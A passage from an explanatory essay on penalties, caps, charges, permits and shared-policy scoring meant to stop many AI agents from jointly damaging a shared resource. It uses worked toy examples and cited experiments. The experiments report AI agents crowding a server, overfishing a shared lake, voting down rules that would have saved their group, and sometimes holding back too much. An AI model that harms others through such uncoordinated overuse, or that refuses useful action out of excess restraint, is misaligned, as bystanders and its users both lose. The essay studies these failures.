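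Agent i can't change the last term, because it describes a world without agent i. So any action that raises the agent's reward raises G by the same amount. In the examples above, G is total gains minus damage, so the reward is the agent's gain minus its marginal effect. This holds on every damage curve, and it doesn't require the rewards to add up to G.

The result also guarantees that agents reach an equilibrium if they change their choices one at a time, because each change that benefits the agent raises G, and G can't rise forever when the number of combinations is limited. Starting from 100 assistants on the n² curve, the first to leave raises G by 0.79 and the 40th raises it by 0.01. None of the remaining 60 wants to leave. However, the guarantee covers only changes by one agent. If 100 assistants all repeat a nest's location, that is also an equilibrium, although G would be higher if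 they all stopped.

Agents that learn at the same time may never settle. If 100 assistants are on the site and damage is n²/100, each has a penalty of 1.99 for a gain of 1.2. Each would do better to leave if the others stayed, but if all 100 leave, a single visitor would have a penalty of only 0.01, so all 100 come back. The group alternates between net gains of 20 and zero, and never gets near the 36 that the correct penalties make possible. A larger penalty wouldn't stop the alternation, nor would a smaller one that still made leaving attractive.

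Slower adjustment would let the number of assistants on the site settle. If only 10% of those that want to change do so in each round, the number falls on average from 100 to 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59, and then stays close to 60. Random choice also works well here. If each of the 100 assistants independently visits with a probability of about 60%, the expected net gain is 35.8. A few visitors too many or too few reduce the net gain only slightly on this curve, but on the step curve a few too many would crash the site.

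### Idle capacity without a penalty

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) might look like evidence of over-restraint among current AI agents. In the experiment, each of 16 agents had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report that every agent read still listed it as down.

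In one set of controlled tests, 12 agents with unfinished jobs had to choose whether to try server A after it had recovered. Under the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. This was a kind of restraint, but it came from old information. When the agents were told that a failed server could recover, and their reports marked the figures as delayed, the share that tried server A rose to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

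Crowding caused the later waste. In the final round, nine agents had jobs left. Server A could complete six and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to server A, with these results:

| Model | Requests sent to server A (of 216) | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 |
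| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 or fewer | 4.88 |

Opus refused the other four requests. Gemini leaned the other way and sent 147 requests to the smaller server.

The experiment told each agent to finish its own job, with no penalty and no shared goal. The agents weren't holding back for the sake of the group, and they weren't following their own interests well either. If eight others choose server A, a ninth agent has a 6/9 chance of succeeding there but would be certain to succeed on server B, so everyone choosing server A is not an equilibrium.

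Agents that knew the capacities and the number of rivals, pursued their own jobs and chose independently would settle on server A with a probability of 0.81 and complete 7.29 jobs on average. With the best common probability, 0.74, they would complete 7.40. A difference reward would make 0.74 an equilibrium, so incentives perfectly aligned with the group would add roughly 0.11 of a job. The groups in which everyone chose server A fell 1.40 jobs short of 7.40, and nearly all of that loss came from agents responding identically to the same message.

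The study therefore provides little evidence about whether impact penalties are too strong, but it supports the concern about simultaneous learners. A difference reward would be 0 for an agent on crowded server A and 1 for an agent that moved to the empty server B. If all nine followed it there, the group would complete two jobs instead of six.

Giving agents different inputs helped some models. When each agent in a group received its own random number, with no instructions for using it, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol averaged 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Haiku chose server A every time in all three conditions. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing didn't reliably spread them out.

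### Capping each agent's effect

Instead of weighing gains against damage, a designer might cap each agent's effect at some small number ε. Whether this limits the total damage from N agents to Nε depends on the curve and on which effect the cap covers.

A cap on marginal effects works if damage is convex, because N marginal effects then never fall short of the total:

D(N) ≤ N × [D(N) − D(N−1)] ≤ Nε

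A cap on the effect each agent would have alone works if damage is concave, because N of those effects then never fall short of it:

D(N) ≤ N × D(1) ≤ Nε

A cap on marginal effects can fail when each added agent does less damage than the one before. With damage of 10√n and 100 agents, every marginal effect is 0.50, so a cap of 0.6 is met and seems to limit the damage to 60, but the damage is 100. A cap on the effect each agent would have alone can fail when each added agent does more damage than the one before. With damage of n²/100, one agent alone does 0.01, so a cap of 0.01 seems to limit the damage from 100 agents to 1, but the damage is again 100. On the curve with a step at 60 agents, both effects are zero when there are 100 agents, so both caps allow a crash however small ε is.

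A marginal cap can still limit total damage if agents arrive one at a time and the system turns away any agent that would add more than ε at that moment. The additions then sum to at most Nε on every curve. The first assistant to reveal a nest would add 10, so the system would turn it away. On the step curve, the system would turn away the 60th visitor. The cap fails when many agents start together, or when the designer checks their effects only after they have all acted.

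Even a valid cap can restrain far too much. On the n² curve, with 100 assistants that could visit and a gain of 1.2 each, a designer who wants to keep the damage below 36 however many assistants visit would set ε at 0.36. Only 18 assistants could then visit, doing damage of 3.24, less than a tenth of what the designer was willing to accept. The net gain would be 18.4 instead of 36.

The total damage allowed under a per-agent cap also grows with the number of agents. Spulber shows what happens when a regulator limits every factory to the pollution it would emit in the best outcome. The factories don't pay for the pollution they are still allowed to emit, so too many open and total pollution exceeds the best level. Copies of an AI agent are much easier to add than factories. If an operator can run ten times as many assistants, a cap of ε on each allows ten times the total damage.

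## Penalties that take the damage curve into account

A cap on each agent lets total damage grow with the number of agents. Better rules need some information about the whole group, and two cases from the last section can test them. On the bird site, 100 assistants each gain 1.2 from a visit, and n visits do n²/100 damage. The net gain is highest, at 36, when 60 assistants visit. In the nest leak, 100 assistants each gain 0.8 from repeating a rare bird's location, and n repetitions do 10√n damage. None of them should repeat it, but once all 100 do, the marginal penalty is 0.50, which is less than each assistant's gain and so doesn't stop them. The net loss is 20.

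### A charge that follows the damage curve

If one company runs all the assistants, a regulator can bill it for the total damage. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) recommends this for a single polluter, saying that the tax at each level of pollution should equal the harm at that level. On the bird site, the company would pay 0.01 for one visit, 36 for 60 visits and 100 for 100 visits. It keeps the gains minus the damage, so it chooses 60 visits. In the nest leak, it compares gains of 80 with a bill of 100 and stops all the assistants. With 200 assistants, it compares gains of 160 with a bill of 141 and lets them all speak, which is also the best outcome.

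To set this kind of penalty, the regulator has to know the damage curve but not what a visit is worth. Setting a fixed charge or a fixed limit well requires knowing both. Suppose the regulator expects a visit to be worth 1.2. It either charges 1.19 per visit, the marginal effect at 60 visitors, or allows at most 60 visits. The table shows the net gain if the true value is 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6.

| Value of a visit | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
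|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of visits | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Net gain, bill equal to total damage | 16 | 36 | 64 |
| Net gain, fixed charge of 1.19 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Net gain, limit of 60 visits | 12 | 36 | 60 |

The fixed charge does badly even when the regulator guesses correctly, because identical assistants either all visit or all stay away. It would do better if visits differed in value, since only the less valuable ones would then stop.

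Many economists concluded from a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman that limits can work better than taxes when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply. Kaplow and Shavell argued against this view, pointing out that Weitzman's result assumes a tax with one fixed rate. A polluter could instead look up its tax in a table with rising rates, as taxpayers already do for income tax.

With many companies, the right rate for each depends on how much the others pollute. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the regulator add up everyone's pollution at the end of each week and then set the rate, or announce a rate in advance based on the week before. They expect either method to come close to the best outcome after a modest number of rounds.

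For AI agents, whether the number of visits settles depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose the values of 100 possible visits are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and each week's charge is last week's marginal damage. Starting from 100 visits, the weekly number goes to 50, 75, 63 and 69, and settles at 67, which is the best number. If the values lie between 0 and 2 instead, the number alternates between 100 and 0 forever. It would be even less stable if the agents were copies of one model that valued their visits alike.

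Weekly adjustment also fails in the nest leak. When all 100 assistants repeat the location, the rate is 0.50 every week and none of them stops. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that step-by-step adjustment in a similar scheme with permits can end at a local optimum if harm isn't convex.

Kaplow and Shavell describe a better method for this case in another footnote. Before anyone acts, each company reports how much it would pollute at every possible tax rate. The regulator adds up the reports and announces the rate. In the nest leak, the regulator would learn from the reports that 100 repeats are worth only 80, so it could set a rate above 0.8 and stop them all. Kaplow and Shavell think this works almost perfectly with many companies. When there are only a few, each has more reason to misreport.

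### Shares that add up to the damage

A regulator that only knows how much damage has happened can still divide it up:

penalty of agent i = D(N) × wᵢ / (sum of all the w's)

The weights w could be request counts, marginal effects or blame scores. Marginal effects fail as weights when harm is overdetermined. RECON, the method for robots in corridors, avoids this problem by adding a constant.

An agent's Shapley value is the damage it adds, averaged over every order in which the agents could have arrived. These values always sum to the total damage, and interchangeable agents have equal values.

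The Shapley value is most useful when agents differ. Suppose a clinic has one agent that can read patients' records and two that can send emails. A leak needs the reader and at least one sender, and causes 100 units of damage. The reader's marginal effect is 100 and each sender's is zero, because the other sender could have sent the email. Under the Shapley value, the reader's penalty is about 67, because it completes the leak whenever it isn't the first to arrive. Each sender's penalty is about 17, because it completes the leak only if it arrives after the reader and before the other sender.

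An exact calculation may need the damage for every possible group. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 100 agents form about 10³⁰, so in practice a designer would average over a random sample of orders.

For interchangeable agents, the Shapley value is the average share. As shown in the last section, average shares stop the nest leak but let too many assistants onto the bird site. They can also restrain assistants too much. In a group of 200, the best outcome is for everyone to repeat the location, but the average share falls below 0.8 only when at least 157 assistants are already doing so, so no assistant will be the first to repeat it.

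Shares also reward an agent when others cause the same harm. An assistant that is the only one to leak a patient's record gets a penalty of 100. If nine assistants from other companies also leak it, the first assistant's penalty drops to 10, although the patient is no better off.

### A test of penalties across a network

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), assigns penalties this way across a network of agents. The system logs every agent's actions and raises an alarm when a measure such as inequality or load drifts upward. It then traces which earlier actions probably influenced the harmful event and gives each agent a responsibility score, with the scores for each event summing to one. Each responsible agent loses λ times its score for 25 steps. If an agent draws two penalties within 100 seconds, the system installs a filter that blocks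 its forbidden actions.

The penalties for one event therefore sum to λ at each step. But λ comes from the budget for interventions rather than the damage, so the penalties would match the damage only by coincidence.

Alqithami tested the system in two simulated games, mainly comparing the same learning agents with and without it. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and taking too large a share counts as a violation. Violations fell in 96% of the 324 settings, by a median of 11.9%. The benefit shrank in larger groups. In a separate test on the resource game, it was 1.5% with 500 agents, or 4.1% if one in twenty agents was hostile.

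Alqithami also ran parts of the system alone, with these violation rates in the resource game:

| | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No accountability system | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Penalties only | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| Filters only | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Full system | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Essentially all of the benefit came from the filters. Alqithami nevertheless concludes that local penalties are enough to achieve global goals, which these figures contradict. The responsibility scores did matter, because without them the system did no better than having no system at all. They seem to have helped by identifying which agents to filter. The penalties may have been too small compared with what a greedy agent gained, so the experiment doesn't rule out that larger ones would work.

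### Penalties for what an action sets off

Sturm proposes a "super-Pigouvian" policy for the problem of two stable outcomes. A marginal subsidy or penalty is set as if everyone else will carry on as before, whereas Sturm's policy also takes into account how later agents respond.

In the earlier example with two households, total output is 3 if both stay in traditional work (1.5 each), 2.5 if one moves to industry, and 4 if both do. The households now choose in turn, and the government sets each one's pay so that the difference in pay between its two options equals the resulting difference in final total output.

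Suppose the first household has chosen industry. If the second also chooses industry, output is 4 instead of 2.5, so the government pays the second household 3 for industry and 1.5 for traditional work. If the first household has stayed in traditional work, the second's move to industry would lower output from 3 to 2.5, so the government pays it only 1 for industry, less than the 1.5 for traditional work. Either way, the second household does best by making the same choice as the first.

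The first household's choice therefore decides whether output is 4 or 3. The government pays it 2.5 for industrial work or 1.5 for traditional work, so it moves to industry and the second household follows. Their pay totals 5.5 but they produce only 4, so the government takes back 1.5 through taxes that don't depend on what either household chooses.

Sturm proves that every outcome under this policy is efficient, but the proof assumes that households act one at a time and see what the earlier ones did. It also assumes that they correctly predict what would happen after choices that nobody ends up making.

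The practical gains may be small. Sturm fitted a model to South Korea's push into heavy and chemical industries in the 1970s. In that model, the new policy improved on the worst equilibrium under marginal subsidies by only about 2% of those industries' value added, because the new technology cost almost as much as it gained. The figure also depends on productivity-shock settings that Sturm chose to illustrate a case with more than one equilibrium.

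In the model, the two policies differ only near the tipping point, where about 12% of firms use the new technology. There, Sturm's subsidy reaches roughly five times a firm's fixed costs. Sturm notes that much smaller payments would also persuade firms to switch.

For harm, the subsidy becomes a penalty, and it has to count the benefits that other agents gain or lose as well as the damage:

penalty = change in final damage − change in the other agents' final gains

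Suppose all 100 assistants in the nest leak are repeating the location, and each in turn makes a final choice to continue or stop. If the earlier ones have stopped and the later ones will too, an assistant that continues raises the final damage from 0 to 10. Its penalty is 10 instead of 0.50, so it stops, and so does each assistant after it. If seven assistants had already refused to stop, the other 93 would lose more in gains by stopping than they would prevent in damage, and the same formula would let them continue.

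The formula also works for a silent group of 200, where everyone should speak. The first to speak has a penalty of 0.35 instead of 10, because the other 199 will speak whether or not it does. On the bird site, marginal penalties already lead to 60 visitors when assistants act one at a time, so Sturm's policy adds little.

A penalty in an AI's objective is only a number, so nobody has to balance a budget. Requiring the AIs to act in turn is a bigger obstacle, because thousands of assistants may answer users at once without seeing what the others chose. A company that runs all the copies could make them choose one after another, but making one choice for all of them would be easier.

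### Charging a shared policy once

When many copies share a policy, the company can score the policy instead of each copy:

score of the policy = total gains of all copies − D(n)

To calculate this, the company needs to know how many copies acted, what their users gained and how much damage the copies did together. The company counts the damage once, so it doesn't compare one user's gain with the damage done by all the copies. If the training method needs a separate score for every copy, the company can divide the total by the number of copies.

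On the bird site, the best policy is for each assistant to visit with a probability of about 60%. In the nest leak, the best policy is silence, but ordinary training might never find it.

| Chance that each assistant repeats the location | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gains minus damage | −20 | −22.9 | −30.6 | −23.2 | 0 |

A small move from 100% towards silence lowers the score, so a method that improves the policy in small steps would go back to 100%. The score is correct at every point, but the company also has to try widely different policies, including complete silence.

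A shared policy could do slightly better on the bird site if exactly 60 assistants visited. The company could number the assistants and let only the first 60 go. Language models can use labels like this, but they may need to be told how. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model a set of targets, each of which only one agent could take at a time. With the models' randomness turned off, the agents completed no episodes, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". They picked the same target, collided and then changed their choices in the same way.

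Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from the shared scene how the team should divide the targets, and to take the part that matched its label. Across all their settings, including some where the agents had to choose the same target, 99.6% of episodes succeeded, compared with 71.1% when each agent instead tried to predict the others' choices.

If several companies use the site, each can pay for the damage its whole fleet adds. Carlton and Loury's fixed charge, combined with a tax on output, likewise makes a new firm pay for the damage it adds. As with individual agents, the companies' bills don't generally add up to the total damage.

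### A limit on the total

When damage begins at a threshold, the simplest rule is to limit the number of agents. If the bird site crashes at 60 visitors, the host can issue 59 permits and refuse requests from assistants without one. This works even if the site has already crashed under 100 assistants. Every marginal penalty is then zero, but the 41 assistants without permits still have to leave.

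A limit also suits the n² curve if the host knows what visits are worth and sets the limit at 60. In the nest leak, only a limit of zero achieves the best outcome, and a moderate limit is worse than none. Issuing 50 permits, which halves the number of assistants, produces gains of 40 and damage of 71. That is a net loss of 31, compared with 20 when there is no limit.

The permits also have to reach the assistants whose users value a visit most. Suppose that on the bird site 50 users value a visit at 2 and another 50 value it at 0.9, and the host issues 50 permits. If the host hands them out at random, the average net gain is 47.5. If users can trade them, those who value a visit at 2 end up with all the permits, and the net gain is 75.

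Trading also lets the regulator learn from the permit price how much firms value doing more. Kaplow and Shavell recommend issuing more permits when their price is above the marginal damage and fewer when it is below. Under a fixed quota without trading, the regulator dictates how much each firm does and gets no such information.

They also describe numbered permits, where the fee for using permit i equals the damage done by the ith unit. On the bird site, permit 1 would cost 0.01 to use, permit 60 would cost 1.19 and permit 61 would cost 1.21. Low-numbered permits have low fees, so their market price rises until each permit in use costs 1.19 in total, price plus fee, and 60 assistants visit. Each assistant therefore has the right incentive, and the fees paid to the host sum to exactly 36, the damage done. The rest of what the assistants pay goes to whoever first owned the permits.

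This scheme works only if each permit has a higher fee than the one before. In the nest leak, the fees would fall from 10 for permit 1 to 0.35 for permit 200. If the regulator issued 200 permits, the 100 assistants would use the cheapest ones, numbers 101 to 200, and pay 41 in fees while causing damage of 100.

### What if everyone did the same?

An agent could also restrain itself by asking what would happen if everyone did what it is about to do, a test philosophers call universalisation. On the bird site, 100 visits have a net gain of 20, so the test supports visiting and all 100 assistants go, although 60 visits would be better. In the nest leak, the test correctly leads assistants to stay silent when there are 100 of them and to speak when there are 200.

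Asking what would happen if everyone visited the bird site with the same probability gives a better result. The best probability is then 60%, as for a shared policy. If the site crashes at 60 visitors, the best probability is about one half, which gives an expected net gain of 57. Permits could achieve 70.8 in that case.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried universalisation on language models in a simulation called GovSim. In its main scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if fewer than five tons are left. Starting with a full lake, each agent can catch ten tons a month indefinitely. Across this and two similar scenarios, the best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource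 for all 12 months in 53% of runs.

Piatti and colleagues found that prompting agents to universalise made the fish last significantly longer. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing test with some newer models and only a few runs of each. Their results included:

| Model | Months survived without the prompt | With it | Tons caught per agent without it | With it |
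|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |

An agent could sustainably catch at most 120 tons over the year. Without the universalisation prompt, GPT-4o had been fishing too little, so the prompt corrected too much restraint as well as too little.

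Besides the moral question, however, the prompt included a warning that the fish would decline next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This amount came from the simulation, so the agents didn't have to work it out. The experiment therefore shows that many models will respect a limit when someone gives it to them, but nobody gives one to an assistant deciding whether to open the bird site.

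Universalisation also assumes that others will do the same. Without the prompt, four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept fish in the lake for a year. GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month but cut back after the others objected. With three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish lasted 6.3 months on average. With two DeepSeek-V3 and three GPT-4o-mini agents, they lasted one month. By then, the early damage was too great for talking to help.

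All of these models are now old. Yuan and colleagues tested their instructions for dividing up the work in more recent GovSim runs. Agents given these instructions gained 400 in total, compared with 207 when each agent was asked to predict the others.

Letting agents make their own rules has been less successful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could write rules for their fishery, including penalties for large catches, and vote on them. They proposed rules that would have saved the group but voted them down. More time to reason helped somewhat.

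More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish others that didn't contribute. Reasoning models were more likely to avoid paying to punish and to let others contribute, which left everyone worse off. If agents have to pay to penalize one another, they may never do it.

### Who can see the whole population?

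Almost all of these methods need information that a single agent lacks. An assistant on the bird site might notice that a page loads slowly, but it can't tell whether there are 40 other assistants or 400, or how much harm the next one would do. The site's host can count requests and measure delays, but it may not know which requests come from copies of the same model. The company that runs the model knows how many copies it has sent but sees little of the damage. The host and the company would have to share their figures, or report them to a third party that adds them up, as polluters do in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme.

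### Estimating the curve in stages

A company could estimate the damage curve by allowing different numbers of its assistants on the site, such as 20, 40 and 80, and measuring the damage each evening. Some evenings are busy for other reasons, so it should assign the numbers to evenings at random. Otherwise it might test 80 assistants on the night of the television programme and blame them for damage caused by human visitors.

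Large changes in the number of assistants give more precise estimates of the marginal effect than small ones. Suppose n assistants cause damage of n²/100 and each measurement has a typical error of 5. Comparing 100 assistants with 99 gives a marginal effect of 1.99 with an error of about 7, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Comparing 100 with 80 gives a difference of 36, or 1.8 per assistant with an error of about 0.35. This slightly underestimates the marginal effect at 100 assistants but is 20 times as precise.

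Predicting the damage well beyond the last stage is much harder. If a company releases a feature to 1% of its users, 25 assistants might visit the bird site instead of 2,500. On a power curve, the full release would do 100ᵏ times as much damage: 10 times as much if k is ½, 100 times if k is 1 and 10,000 times if k is 2. Suppose k is really 2, so that going from 25 assistants to 50 quadruples the damage. If a measurement error makes the damage look only 3.5 times as large, the estimate of k would be about 1.8, and the predicted increase would be about 4,100 times instead of 10,000.

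A company can also vary only the number of its own assistants. If it runs 40 of the 100 on the site, it can measure how damage changes between 60 and 100 assistants, but not below 60. Those measurements are enough to calculate a marginal penalty, but not to bill all the companies together for the total damage.

Data from below a threshold may not reveal it. If the site crashes at 60 assistants, tests with 10, 20, 40 and 59 all show zero damage. Those results fit a curve that stays at zero just as well as one that jumps at 60, so more tests in the same range wouldn't help.

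Other measurements might show where the server's limit is. If 50 assistants use 83% of its memory, and use has risen steadily with the number of assistants, the limit is probably near 60 assistants. The host could also copy the site and send the copy more and more simulated visitors until it crashes. Both methods rely on knowing what kind of failure to expect. Neither would show how many slow evenings it takes before the volunteer gives up on the site.

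If the location of a threshold is uncertain, the regulator can still charge the company for the expected harm. Kaplow and Shavell prove that this is the best available tax on a single firm, as long as the uncertainty about harm is unrelated to the firm's costs. Suppose 50 assistants have used the site safely, a crash does damage of 100, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 51 to 100. Each further assistant then adds 2 to the expected damage for a gain of 1.2, so a company that pays for the expected damage stops at 50. If the threshold could be anywhere from 51 to 200, each further assistant adds only 0.67, and the company sends all 100. The evidence from safe use is the same in both cases, so the company's decision depends on what the regulator believes would happen with more assistants than anyone has tried.

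Staged release is least useful when the first few agents do most of the harm. In the nest leak, a trial with one assistant does a tenth of the damage 100 would do, and the leak can't be undone. A safer trial would use a made-up nest and count how many people go looking for it.
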